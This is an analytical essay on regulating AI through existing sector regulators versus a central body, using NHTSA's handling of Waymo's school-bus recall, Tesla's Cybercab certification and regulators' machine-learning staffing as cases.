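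A company can learn from such documents what four regulators want without asking each one separately. But the letter also includes a complaint, quoted in *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore 2026), that companies' engagement with regulators "has not been consistently early or open". The forum can ask companies to come forward sooner, but only a member with the legal power to compel them can do so. Loosemore also notes that people who send agents to use public services are not these regulators' main concern, and that, as far as he knows, nobody senior in government has published a position on the practice. Better coordination among the four can't fill this gap because none of them is responsible for it.

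No vehicle regulator belongs to the DRCF, so the forum would have little to do with the carmaker's model. The data regulator might look at the cars' recordings of pedestrians, and the competition authority at who could buy those recordings, but neither would assess the braking. The DRCF is much better suited to the social media company's recommender, since Ofcom could consider harm to children while the data regulator looked at how the company used people's viewing histories. If Ofcom wanted the platform to estimate users' ages and the data regulator thought the method too intrusive, the forum could help them find a compromise. Otherwise, the platform would have to satisfy both or go to court.

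Ministers can put pressure on regulators without creating the single AI regulator that some in Britain want. DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* says that ministers have asked 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on progress every year. These plans and reports could reveal where two regulators are working against each other, but they don't give either one authority over the other.

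### A law for whatever is left over

Under a residual law, the central authority would have no jurisdiction over the finished car, because NHTSA already has it. Jurisdiction during training is less clear, because NHTSA's powers concern vehicles and their equipment, and a model in a data centre may be neither. If jurisdiction depended on who would supervise the eventual product, the central authority would never supervise the driving model. If it depended on who supervises the model at its current stage, the central authority would be responsible during training, and NHTSA would take over once the carmaker put the model in cars.

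The United States has no direct counterpart to Ofcom, but its Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices by most companies. If that power counts as jurisdiction, a residual law would apply to very little. If it doesn't, the same recommender would fall under the central authority in the United States and under Ofcom in Britain.

If two bodies both claim authority over a model, they can ask a court to decide. The worse case is when each assumes the other is responsible, because then nobody examines the model and no dispute arises to reveal the mistake. Legislators could reduce this risk by listing products, such as software that steers a road vehicle, and naming a regulator for each. They would have to keep the list up to date, and a model whose use shifted from cars to drones would change regulators.

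A horizontal law limited to registration and incident reports avoids most of this because it doesn't have to divide up models. The carmaker would register the planned training run, and the central authority would send NHTSA a copy. Crash reports would go to NHTSA as they do now. The authority would collect only the incident reports that a road regulator has little reason to ask for, such as reports that the model's parameters were stolen. It could question the carmaker's answers but could not demand the model unless the legislature added that power. If it suspected that the model could do much more than drive, it could tell NHTSA and legislators, and NHTSA would continue to supervise the cars.

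### Delay, blame and advice without power

Passing a problem from one body to another takes time. Suppose NHTSA notices a pattern of crashes and waits three weeks for a hub to sign a confidentiality agreement, obtain the model and find engineers. In that time, a thousand cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover 2.1 million miles and, at one injury crash per million miles, have about two more injury crashes. But NHTSA would already know about the crashes, so it could press the carmaker to restrict the cars at once and use the three weeks to find out whether the proposed fix works. A standing agreement with the hub would also avoid most of the paperwork.

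Putting everything in one department doesn't guarantee speed either. CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department, but a White House official cited problems coordinating with that department as a reason to move the centre's leaders, according to an account that Reuters relayed.

Shared work can also make it unclear who is responsible. If a hub approves the carmaker's simulated tests and the cars then fail to detect cyclists at dusk, NHTSA can blame the hub's advice, the hub can say it only advised, and the carmaker will cite the hub's approval to both. A statute can limit this by naming NHTSA as the decision-maker and requiring it to publish the hub's advice and explain any departure from it. This would be difficult with CAISSI as the hub unless it started publishing again.

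The lack of power is harder to overcome. Lorna McGregor, a law professor at the University of Essex, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that many civil society groups distrust Britain's reliance on existing law because they see little enforcement. An adviser that can neither obtain a model nor stop its use could add to that impression. For cars on the road, the sector regulator can supply the power the adviser lacks. NHTSA can demand information from the carmaker and, if the law lets it share confidential material, ask the hub's engineers to analyse it.

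A central hub of engineers helps only once a regulator knows it has something to investigate. All four members of the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) have enforcement powers, yet some companies still didn't approach them early about AI agents. An updated registration would reveal that a developer was quietly adapting its driving model for another use, which adding engineers to the hub would not.

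## Whether sector regulators have the machine-learning skill

NHTSA can demand the carmaker's test results, but they are of little use unless someone at the agency can tell a good test from a bad one. Machine-learning skill covers three kinds of work: judging the test evidence that a developer submits, examining how the developer trained the model, and running independent tests. Critics of sector regulators often treat it as a single skill that a regulator either has or lacks, but a regulator could be good at one kind of work and bad at another, and some of its tasks require only one.

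### What each task requires

Suppose the carmaker reports that a new version of its driving model passed 9,990 of 10,000 simulated near misses, a failure rate of 0.1%. A good reviewer would ask about the ten failures. If 200 of the scenes involved cyclists at dusk and all ten failures were among them, the model failed 5% of those scenes, a serious problem that is easy to miss in the average. The reviewer would also ask whether the carmaker had trained the model on the same scenes, and how closely the simulator matches real roads. The reviewer needs to know statistics and traffic well to do this, but doesn't need to be able to build a driving model.

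Examining the training takes more specialised skill. Engineers would look at the data, the code and the objective, the quantity that training pushes the model to improve. They might find that the carmaker's recordings include hardly any cyclists at night, or that the objective penalises delay so heavily that the model learned to squeeze past cyclists. With a recommender, they would check whether the company had trained it to maximise viewing time. Few people can do this well unless they have trained large models themselves, and AI companies want to hire those who have.

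Independent testing takes equipment as well as people. For the driving model, the regulator would need a track or a simulator, its own library of scenes, and access to the model. It can sometimes rely on outsiders instead. In 2015, two researchers remotely broke into a Jeep Cherokee's entertainment system, sent commands to its steering and brakes, and brought it to a stop on a busy highway. NHTSA then requested a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles, according to *Automated Technologies* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The agency had to understand the researchers' evidence, but it didn't have to find the flaw itself.

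Most regulatory tasks rely on judging evidence, and fewer require a close look at training:

| Task | Judging test evidence | Examining training | Running independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a possible defect in crash reports | Yes, mainly statistics | No | No |
| Checking how a carmaker certified a car | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Checking that a software fix worked | Yes | If the fault comes back | Yes |
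| Writing a driving test for all models | Yes | Helpful | Yes |
| Reviewing a platform's risk assessment | Yes | To learn what the recommender maximises | Yes, often with test accounts |
| Deciding whether a "specialised" model is really general | Yes | Yes | Yes |

NHTSA is already doing some of this work. It is checking whether a software fix stopped Waymo's driverless taxis from illegally passing school buses, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). It is also examining how Tesla certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or conventional mirrors. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) explains that the agency wants to see the process and technical data Tesla relied on, and how far the certification depended on treating some federal standards as inapplicable. A lawyer and a vehicle engineer could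 probably do most of the Cybercab review without knowing much about machine learning.

Writing a driving test for automated vehicles is harder. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rule that would begin by asking the public how to assess automated driving. NHTSA expects to identify specific driving skills and test them in ways that are objective, practicable and repeatable. Its test writers will have to anticipate how a developer could train a model to pass the tests without making it drive better outside them.

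NHTSA doesn't have to do all the research itself. Jonathan Morrison, who now runs the agency, told senators in written answers before his confirmation that it must carry out or sponsor research where none exists, and that this takes time (Senate Commerce Committee, *Democratic Questions for the Record*, 2025). A regulator can pay a university or test laboratory to run trials, but it still needs someone who can specify the work and recognise poor results.

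### What auditors found at the Department of Transportation

GAO's 2020 report on NHTSA's parent department is the best official evidence on American regulators' skills. GAO interviewed 15 people from industry, research, safety groups, and state and local bodies about the skills needed to oversee automated cars, trucks and trains. They most often mentioned regulatory expertise, engineering, data analysis and cybersecurity. An official in Pittsburgh, where companies test self-driving cars, wanted regulators to employ programmers or software engineers who understand how a vehicle's systems work. Crash investigators suggested that NHTSA look for patterns in the data from automated vehicles' crash recorders, as the aviation regulator already does with aircraft.

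The list does not include machine learning by name, although software engineering and data analysis overlap with it. Someone with the four skills could judge much of a carmaker's test evidence, but would need further expertise to examine how the carmaker trained its model.

GAO found that the department had identified three of the four skills but had left cybersecurity out of its plans for overseeing automated technology. The department surveyed its staff in 2016 and 2020 and found gaps in regulatory expertise and data analysis. However, it sent neither survey to some of the people whose skills mattered most, such as statisticians and mathematicians in data analysis jobs. GAO made four recommendations:

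- identify all cybersecurity jobs and include the relevant ones in workforce planning;
- assess skill gaps in the main occupations that oversee automated technology;
- measure progress in closing those gaps regularly, and make sure that agencies such as NHTSA offer training;
- find out which recruiting methods work, including special pay.

The department agreed with three of GAO's four recommendations and partly agreed with the fourth, on measuring progress. GAO lists all four as still open. In January 2026, more than five years after the report, the department told GAO that it had not yet assessed skill gaps in the key jobs. It planned to do so once it had a dedicated workforce planner, but gave no date for either the planner or the assessment.

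In June 2026, GAO sent the Transportation Secretary a letter, *Priority Open Recommendations*, that criticises the department for not consistently assessing and addressing skills and staffing gaps in its most important jobs. The letter's examples of staffing problems come from aviation, so they are weak evidence about NHTSA. But GAO also repeated a call it first made in 2017 for a comprehensive plan to manage the department's work on automated vehicles.

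This is good evidence that the department doesn't know what its staff can do. It is weaker evidence that they can't judge a driving model, because GAO reviewed workforce planning without testing anyone's skills, and only a small share of the department's roughly 55,000 employees in 2020 worked at NHTSA. Still, after five years without an assessment, the department can't offer much evidence that its staff have the skills.

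### The cuts at NHTSA

NHTSA then lost some of its automated vehicle specialists. *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous* (Ionescu, 2025) summarised Washington Post reporting that the agency would lose 70 to 80 of its roughly 800 staff that February, about half through firings and half through buyouts. Those fired included three of the seven people who oversaw automated vehicle safety. One fired engineer said that very few people in the federal government had understood the subject adequately, and that almost nobody who did was left.

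More departures followed. Over 25% of NHTSA's staff were leaving as of July 2025, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2025). The agency had 554 active employees in January 2026, about 30% below its 2024 peak of 790, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026).

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, gave similar figures at a hearing in February 2026. According to Transportation Today's *Congress members warn 'gutting' NHTSA puts Americans at risk*, she said that NHTSA had lost a quarter of its employees, that its automation office at one point had only four people, and that the agency had opened 41% fewer recall investigations in 2025 than in 2024. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, said at the same hearing that the automation and defects offices were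 astoundingly small for a country as large as the United States.

The fall in investigations is worrying, but it is a poor measure of machine-learning skill because investigations cover every kind of vehicle defect, and their number also depends on how many complaints come in and what the agency's leaders want to pursue. Investigations fell by a larger percentage than staff did, so the smaller staff may not fully explain the drop. The loss of three of seven automation specialists is more relevant, though it probably overstates the damage because NHTSA's research and enforcement offices also work on automated driving.

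The agency and the department have defended the cuts. In February 2025, a spokesman told Fortune (2025) that NHTSA had kept the positions critical to its safety mission and was still larger than four years earlier. Fortune reported that NHTSA had 675 staff in fiscal 2023 and 805 in fiscal 2024, which supported the claim about its size at the time. By January 2026, the agency was well below even the 2023 figure. Claims Journal reported that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in July 2025 that the department had not cut any safety-critical employees. That month, Morrison told the Senate Commerce Committee in his answers that he would try to ensure the agency had enough staff for its mission, but that he didn't yet know how its staff were divided among its offices.

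There are some signs that NHTSA plans to hire. Its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* provides for 603 full-time positions in fiscal 2026, about 50 more than the number of people at work that January. For 2027, the agency requests the equivalent of 544 full-time staff, down from 590, because 59 posts are moving to a central department fund. Without that move, the total would rise by 13. These figures don't show how many machine-learning engineers NHTSA intends to hire, and there appears to be no public record of the automation office refilling the jobs it lost.

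A February organisation chart from NHTSA (2026) also shows no deputy administrator, head of rulemaking or chief information officer, although the heads of enforcement and vehicle safety research were in place. In its budget request, the agency gives the automation office the job of removing regulatory barriers to automated vehicles. NHTSA is also expanding a programme that exempts some of these vehicles from existing standards. Staff who work on exemptions have less time to examine the carmaker's tests.

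But NHTSA had problems before the cuts. In 2018, Missy Cummings, then a professor at Duke University, told congressional staff that the agency lacked both the expertise and a framework for testing automated vehicles, according to Duke Today's *Technological, Regulatory Innovation Needed to Ensure Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Research*. NHTSA was also slow to issue rules. Congress ordered 22 between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 the agency had issued six, all late, according to the Congressional Research Service. GAO investigated the delays and recommended that NHTSA manage its project schedules better. Rehiring everyone who left would therefore restore an agency that its critics already considered inadequate.

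### British regulators and AISI

Ofcom is in a much stronger position. Andrew Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that it had around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. He did not make clear whether the 100 include the 60. He called the pace of change the biggest challenge but said Ofcom had the resources to meet it. Even 60 specialists would be fifteen times the staff of NHTSA's automation office at its smallest. Only some of them will work on recommenders, because Ofcom also regulates broadcasting, telecoms and post. Even so, Ofcom could plausibly do all three kinds of work on a recommender.

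Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission is at the other extreme. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the same hearing that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to perform its legal functions. She described this as a 35% cut over ten years, during which its duties had grown. The commission expected a small increase in the next financial year. If it suspected that a recommender showed job advertisements mostly to men, it could probably judge a statistical analysis of who saw them, but hiring a team of engineers to examine how the recommender was trained would take up a large part of its budget.

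The data regulator is somewhere between the two. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office said the regulator could always do more with more money and had to choose where it would have most effect. It is also gaining powers to require technical reports and compel witnesses. The reports could make up for some missing skill, since the regulator could require a company to explain in detail how it trained a model instead of reconstructing the process itself, though someone would still have to check the explanation.

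None of the three witnesses came from a vehicle or product-safety regulator, so the hearing provides no comparable figures for the British bodies that would deal with the driving model or the robot controller. The Alan Turing Institute found shortages across British regulators, so it would be unwise to assume that these bodies resemble Ofcom.

Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) counts at least 13 British regulators with responsibilities for AI. If each wanted ten specialists, they would need 130 in total, more than twice as many as Ofcom has. The three regulators at the hearing favoured a co-ordinating body over a single AI regulator, and Stephenson said the government should first give existing regulators enough money to do their own work and work together.

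AISI has about $80 million a year, according to ABC News. That is several times the equality commission's budget, and AISI can spend it on one subject. NHTSA requested $211.9 million for vehicle safety for 2027, but that has to cover everything from seat belts to fuel economy. AISI is therefore much better placed than most sector regulators to examine how a developer trained a model, though its budget doesn't show whether it could judge a carmaker's evidence about cyclists at dusk.

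### Funding the regulator or moving the task

Handing a sector regulator's AI work to a central body, often proposed because the regulator has low capacity, doesn't reduce the amount of work. Suppose five companies each release a new version of a driving model every month, and a proper review of each version takes one engineer 12 weeks. The 60 reviews a year would take 720 weeks of work. An engineer who works 46 weeks a year can finish just under four reviews, so an office of four could do about 15 a year and an office of seven about 27. Reviewing every version would take 16 engineers.

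A central body would need about the same number of engineers. If each cost $400,000 a year, including overheads and computing, a team of 16 would cost $6.4 million a year, or about 3% of NHTSA's vehicle safety request. These assumptions are rough, and a sensible regulator would review only the important updates. Even so, the cost is small enough that a legislature could fix the shortage at NHTSA.

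Hiring the engineers might be harder than budgeting for them. GAO's recommendation on recruitment mentions special pay because government departments struggle to compete for technical staff. A central body in the same government would face much the same difficulty unless the legislature gave it different pay rules, and the legislature could give those rules to NHTSA instead.

The Department of Transportation has tried both approaches. After its inspector general raised the question in 2011, the department assessed the workforce of NHTSA's defects office. The assessment informed a budget request for fiscal 2016 that would have roughly tripled the office's funding and doubled its staff, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. The department later set up a central body for the safety of automated systems, which had 12 specialists in December 2024, according to the U.S. Department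 of Transportation. They averaged more than 20 years' experience, and most of their expertise came from outside the department. A government that wants to spend less on oversight can cut a central body as easily as a sector regulator, and a budget table from the White House (2026) appears to show no spending on this one in fiscal 2027.

A central body would also lack the sector regulator's knowledge of roads. Its engineers could quickly find that the driving model fails in 5% of scenes with cyclists at dusk, but they would need NHTSA's help to decide what to do about it.

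Testing platforms also takes knowledge of the sector. Breeze told the parliamentary committee that most children who report seeing harmful content weren't looking for it, according to Computer Weekly. Someone testing a recommender by searching for posts about self-harm and counting the results would therefore miss much of the problem. Test accounts that only watched football clips could show whether the feed introduced such posts unprompted. Ofcom already knows how children come across this content, though a central body could learn it.

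Supporters of a central body can reply that funding existing regulators is easy to recommend but rarely happens. The equality commission's budget stayed frozen for over a decade, and the Department of Transportation still hasn't assessed the gaps GAO identified in 2020. A new AI institute may attract money that an old regulator can't. There is some evidence for this in Britain, where AISI has a large budget while the equality commission struggles. The evidence is weaker in the United States, where the AI testing centre has a small budget. The reply is partly a prediction about politics, and it could be right in one country and wrong in another.

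The case for a central body is stronger for particular skills. Most regulators would examine a model's training only occasionally, so a shared pool of engineers would be enough. Deciding whether a model sold as specialised is really general is further beyond a sector regulator's experience. NHTSA has no reason to employ people who can test whether a driving model writes code or answers chemistry questions, and a central body would already have them.

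Even then, NHTSA would need a few engineers of its own to notice that the carmaker started from a language model, decide that this deserves a closer look, and understand the central body's answer. An office of four might manage that for one carmaker, but it would have little time left to read the other carmakers' test results.

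## How US vehicle recalls work on a learned driving model

NHTSA has strong legal powers despite its depleted staff, and over the past year it has used several of them on a driving model. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, began driving past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo changed the software and filed a recall, but its taxis kept passing stopped buses. NHTSA is now investigating whether the recall worked.

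### NHTSA's powers over defects

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. None of those standards covers how software drives. NHTSA can act anyway because it also has authority over safety defects, which a vehicle can have even if it meets every standard.

NHTSA usually begins with a preliminary evaluation to find out how common and dangerous a problem is. It can then conduct a longer engineering analysis, and it can demand data from the company at any stage. Companies usually file a recall before NHTSA orders one. If the problem continues after the recall, the agency can open a recall query to examine the remedy.

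Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who called NHTSA's automation and defects offices astoundingly small, expects automated driving to widen these powers considerably. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), he points out that a badly maintained car isn't necessarily defective under federal law, but a driving system that starts a trip in a car unfit to drive could be defective.

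### Waymo and the stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and other drivers must wait. Waymo's cars usually stopped, but some then drove on too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo had already designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other "priority vehicles". The release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car moved off while the stop arm was still out.

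The first incident that Waymo later linked to this fault happened on 22 September. NHTSA opened its investigation 25 days later, on 17 October. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason. The agency's standing order requires companies to report crashes, but not cases where a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a fix before the next regular release. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Meanwhile, Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall.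 Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December. The next day, the agency sent Waymo a formal demand for data, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

By then, every affected car already had the new software, so the recall itself didn't change how the cars drove. It did put on record what the defect was and how Waymo said it had fixed it, which NHTSA could check later. Waymo also updated the whole fleet quickly, within eight weeks of the first known incident, whereas a carmaker replacing a part has to wait for owners to visit a dealer.

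But Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after the update, although Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

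The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate vehicles, described one of these incidents in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a question to a remote assistant, an employee in Michigan who advises the cars, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

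NHTSA opened its recall query on 6 November 2026. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In its summary, NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" without giving a total, but states that most came after the remedy date of 17 November 2025. It will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

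The fix may have reduced weekly incidents even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the remedy date. If NHTSA's count runs up to the opening of the query, it includes roughly 36 school weeks after that date, so most incidents could have come after the fix even if it cut the weekly number by 70%. A growing fleet and closer attention from schools would also have raised the later count. However, the recall was supposed to make the cars wait, so NHTSA would still have good reason to ask questions after a 70% reduction.

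Waymo's evidence of improvement is also limited. The company says it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). But schools were closed for much of that time, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, as a Waymo car did on 22 September.

### Why the fix is hard to verify

If a carmaker recalls cars to replace cracked brake hoses, an inspector can check that a car has the new hose and that the hose holds pressure. The new hose doesn't affect the steering. In a learned driving model, many behaviours depend on the same parameters, so retraining the model to wait for school buses could also change how it responds to fire engines.

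Waymo's fix involved a difficult trade-off of this kind. The company had programmed its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, and the update made waiting for a school bus take precedence. A car that waits too readily could block an ambulance. NHTSA has since complained about driverless cars doing this. Nothing links those incidents to the school-bus update, but anyone testing it would have to check both that the cars wait for school buses and that they don't block emergency vehicles.

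Waymo hasn't disclosed whether it retrained anything. It may have added a rule, such as never moving while a stop arm is out. An engineer can check a rule like that by reading it, but the rule only helps if the car recognises the arm, which is a learned skill. In a statement to Fox 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*), Waymo described working with the school district to collect data on different light patterns. This suggests the company thought recognition might be part of the problem.

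The January incident also had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. The car stopped, requested help from a remote assistant and followed bad advice. The November update could have worked as Waymo described and still not prevented this. NHTSA therefore has to decide whether it is checking that Waymo removed one cause or that the cars now wait for school buses. The second matters more to parents, but requires examining the remote assistants as well as the software. In March, Senator Ed Markey (2026) urged NHTSA to investigate these assistants after finding that companies' standards and qualifications for them varied widely.

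Software also changes much faster than hardware. The August release caused the fault by altering predictions, although the feature that moved cars out of the way already existed. A later release could bring the fault back in the same way. Evidence about the software installed in November 2025 therefore shows fairly little about the software the cars run a year later.

Sample size is less of a problem for school-bus violations than for deaths, because school buses are common. To be 95% confident that a car wrongly passes fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, NHTSA would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation. If a tenth of the 2,895 cars met a stopped bus each school day, the fleet would have that many encounters in about ten school days. But only Waymo has a record of every encounter, and 3,000 encounters in Austin might be poor evidence about a city where the buses have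 different lights.

Recalls of ordinary equipment fail too. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into Ford Maverick pickups whose rear-view camera images still froze after a software update. It opened another into loose hardware in batteries for electric trucks and buses, where manufacturers had repeatedly expanded their recalls. A query alone therefore doesn't show that recalls are unsuited to learned models. But a frozen camera is easier to recognise and reproduce than a mistaken prediction about what a bus driver wants.

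NHTSA could make the next check easier by asking Waymo to keep recordings of its school-bus encounters, including every known failure, and to test each new release against them in simulation. The agency would still need an engineer to judge whether the simulation was realistic.

A horizontal frontier law would have added little, because even one that covered Waymo's driving model would have given the company no reason to test whether a car waits long enough for a school bus.

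Incident reporting under a frontier law would mostly have duplicated what NHTSA already receives. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required crash report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). NHTSA lacked reports of violations that didn't involve a crash, but it could ask for those by extending its own reporting order.

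A frontier authority would have helped most by providing engineers who could examine how the August release changed the car's predictions. But a central hub could lend NHTSA such engineers without imposing new duties on Waymo.

### Cruise and the missing part of the video

Austin's school buses have cameras that film passing cars, so the district could document violations without Waymo's help. Regulators had much less independent evidence after a Cruise robotaxi seriously injured a pedestrian in 2023. *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (Smith, 2026) says that Cruise quickly showed regulators and some journalists a video of a hit-and-run human driver striking the woman first. Cruise didn't show or tell them that its own car had then dragged her about 20 feet.

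Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, less than 1% of what the carmaker's 90-day training run would cost. Cruise suffered far more harm when the state of California took away its licence. Smith stresses that NHTSA oversees defects, while states can order an unsafe vehicle or driver off the road.

In his other example, a driver using Tesla's driver assistance system ran a stop sign in 2019 and hit two people, killing one. Tesla insisted for years that it didn't have key data about the crash. It acknowledged having a copy on its servers only after an independent expert recovered the data from a part of the car.

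A frontier law with whistleblower protections like SB 53's might have led a Cruise employee who had seen the whole video to come forward sooner. But SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, and a protection limited to those might not have covered a case in which one pedestrian was injured. Testing the model before release wouldn't have exposed the company's omission.

A frontier authority would depend on company data at least as much as NHTSA does. A crash on a public road leaves witnesses, and often a police report, but outsiders might never learn of an embarrassing result that a developer omitted from its account of an internal test. The better remedy for both kinds of regulator is a right to the original records, with serious penalties for withholding them.

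### The Cybercab audit

Self-certification also relies on the company's word. Tesla began commercial service with a few Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026, after telling NHTSA that it had certified them as meeting all applicable federal standards. NHTSA opened its audit of that certification the same day and estimated the number of vehicles at 1,000.

This was fast, but the cars were already in service. European regulators would have asked for the evidence first. If the audit finds that Tesla wrongly treated a standard as inapplicable, NHTSA can require a recall to correct the problem.

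The audit can't show whether the Cybercab drives well. Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, so Tesla's certification could be correct even if the driving model regularly misjudged cyclists. NHTSA would then have to find evidence of a defect, as it did with Waymo.

If a frontier law had covered Tesla's model, the company might have had to publish an assessment of it before the launch. NHTSA would have had less need of the assessment as a warning, because Tesla had already notified the agency. Tesla would also have had no reason to cover the missing brake pedal or the car's handling of cyclists in the assessment. A federal driving test under vehicle law could fill the gap more directly.

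### A driving test and a warning letter

NHTSA's planned rule on assessing automated driving, announced in July 2026, could provide such a test. The agency also intends to choose measures that predict and track safety for each driving skill. The first request for comments is planned for October 2026, according to the Office of Management and Budget. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, hopes to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Driverless fleets could grow considerably before then. Waymo has already had to recall thousands of cars a second time and suspend motorway service after its taxis drove through construction zones at speed.

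Morrison wants manufacturers to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". They need to know this because they certify their own cars, and NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* notes that the Vehicle Safety Act requires standards to be strictly objective. Publishing the exact test does little harm for brakes, since a brake that passes on the test track will generally work elsewhere, but a driving model trained on the published scene might not work in other scenes.

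The result of a school bus test would depend on its details. If the car only had to stop for the bus, many of Waymo's faulty cars would have passed, because they stopped and then drove on. The test would have to continue until the bus pulled in its stop arm, preferably with traffic behind the car, and specify whether the car could ask a remote assistant for help.

NHTSA could publish a range of conditions, such as distances, road layouts and light patterns, and choose scenes from that range at random on the day of the test. The carmaker could run thousands of scenes from the same range beforehand and be nearly certain of the result. It is less clear whether a court would accept this as objective enough.

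Morrison has also tried persuasion. In a letter to developers on 8 July (NHTSA, 2026), he described a pattern of driverless cars entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares and traffic cones. He rejected the excuse that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and promised meetings with developers by the end of the month. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identified the real target as Waymo, which was then running driverless cars in 11 American cities.

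The letter set no penalties, as The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* pointed out, but developers knew that NHTSA could open defect investigations if they did nothing. The letter also shows the benefit of a regulator that hears about many incidents in one sector. One blocked fire engine might look like bad luck, but NHTSA could compare incidents across cities and conclude that the cars had a general weakness.

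A frontier authority would have been unlikely to notice this pattern, because a blocked ambulance can kill someone but falls far short of the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Its usual method of making developers write down how they look for unexpected dangers could be more helpful. Fixed tests can't include every kind of emergency, and a developer that has to do this might find some dangers that NHTSA missed. Vehicle law can require this as well. The SELF DRIVE Act, a 2026 House bill, would make manufacturers produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a vehicle is safe enough. Smith objects to other parts of the bill, especially its limits on state laws.

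### Judging the company

Smith offers another way to deal with the limits of testing, which is to assess the company behind the vehicle. In his view, the companies that develop and deploy these vehicles are their drivers, acting through software and remote staff together, so a vehicle can be only as safe as the company responsible for it. Regulators can judge a vehicle's performance after a crash if they have credible data, but establishing its safety directly takes millions of miles on real roads. They can assess the company sooner, so he argues that its trustworthiness is the best available proxy for the safety of its vehicles. In *The Trustworthy Automated Driving Company* (2019), Smith was already urging people to focus less on the technology and more on the companies.

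Smith uses "trustworthiness" to mean conduct that outsiders can observe. A trustworthy company explains why it thinks its vehicles are reasonably safe, is open about failures, supervises the vehicles for as long as they are on the road, and remedies the harm they cause. After a failure, it also looks for related risks. Smith criticises companies that repeatedly announce that there was an issue and that they have fixed it.

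Cruise failed this standard badly by hiding what its car had done. Waymo's record is mixed. It explained the cause of the school-bus fault clearly and filed a recall before NHTSA ordered one, but it also claimed to do better than human drivers while Austin was still reporting violations. Smith also has a mixed view of Waymo's response to a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, when requests from cars at dead traffic lights overwhelmed its remote staff. He credits the company for publicly explaining what had happened, but a federal advisory committee, of which he was vice-chair, had warned about such failures a year earlier.

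The argument explains the January school-bus incident well. The car stopped and sensibly asked for help, so a regulator that examined only the model would not have asked how the company trained the assistant or why one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus.

The weakness of relying on a company's trustworthiness is that an honest company can build a bad model. Waymo's engineers could have been completely candid in August 2025 and still not known how their new release would behave around school buses. A new company also has no record to judge, and a regulator with broad discretion over whom to trust might favour firms with good political connections. Trustworthiness is also hard to turn into the objective standard that the Vehicle Safety Act requires.

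NHTSA could instead use a company's conduct to decide how closely to check its vehicles. If a company had withheld crash data, the agency could demand original sensor recordings after every serious incident and send engineers to watch its tests. A company with a good record could submit summaries and face occasional spot checks.

Smith's approach has something in common with Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to apply frontier rules to whole companies. The account of internal governance required by SB 53 could help a regulator judge whether a company takes warnings seriously. But a company could have excellent procedures for biological weapons risks and careless ones for remote assistants, so NHTSA would learn more from how the company had handled its last recall.

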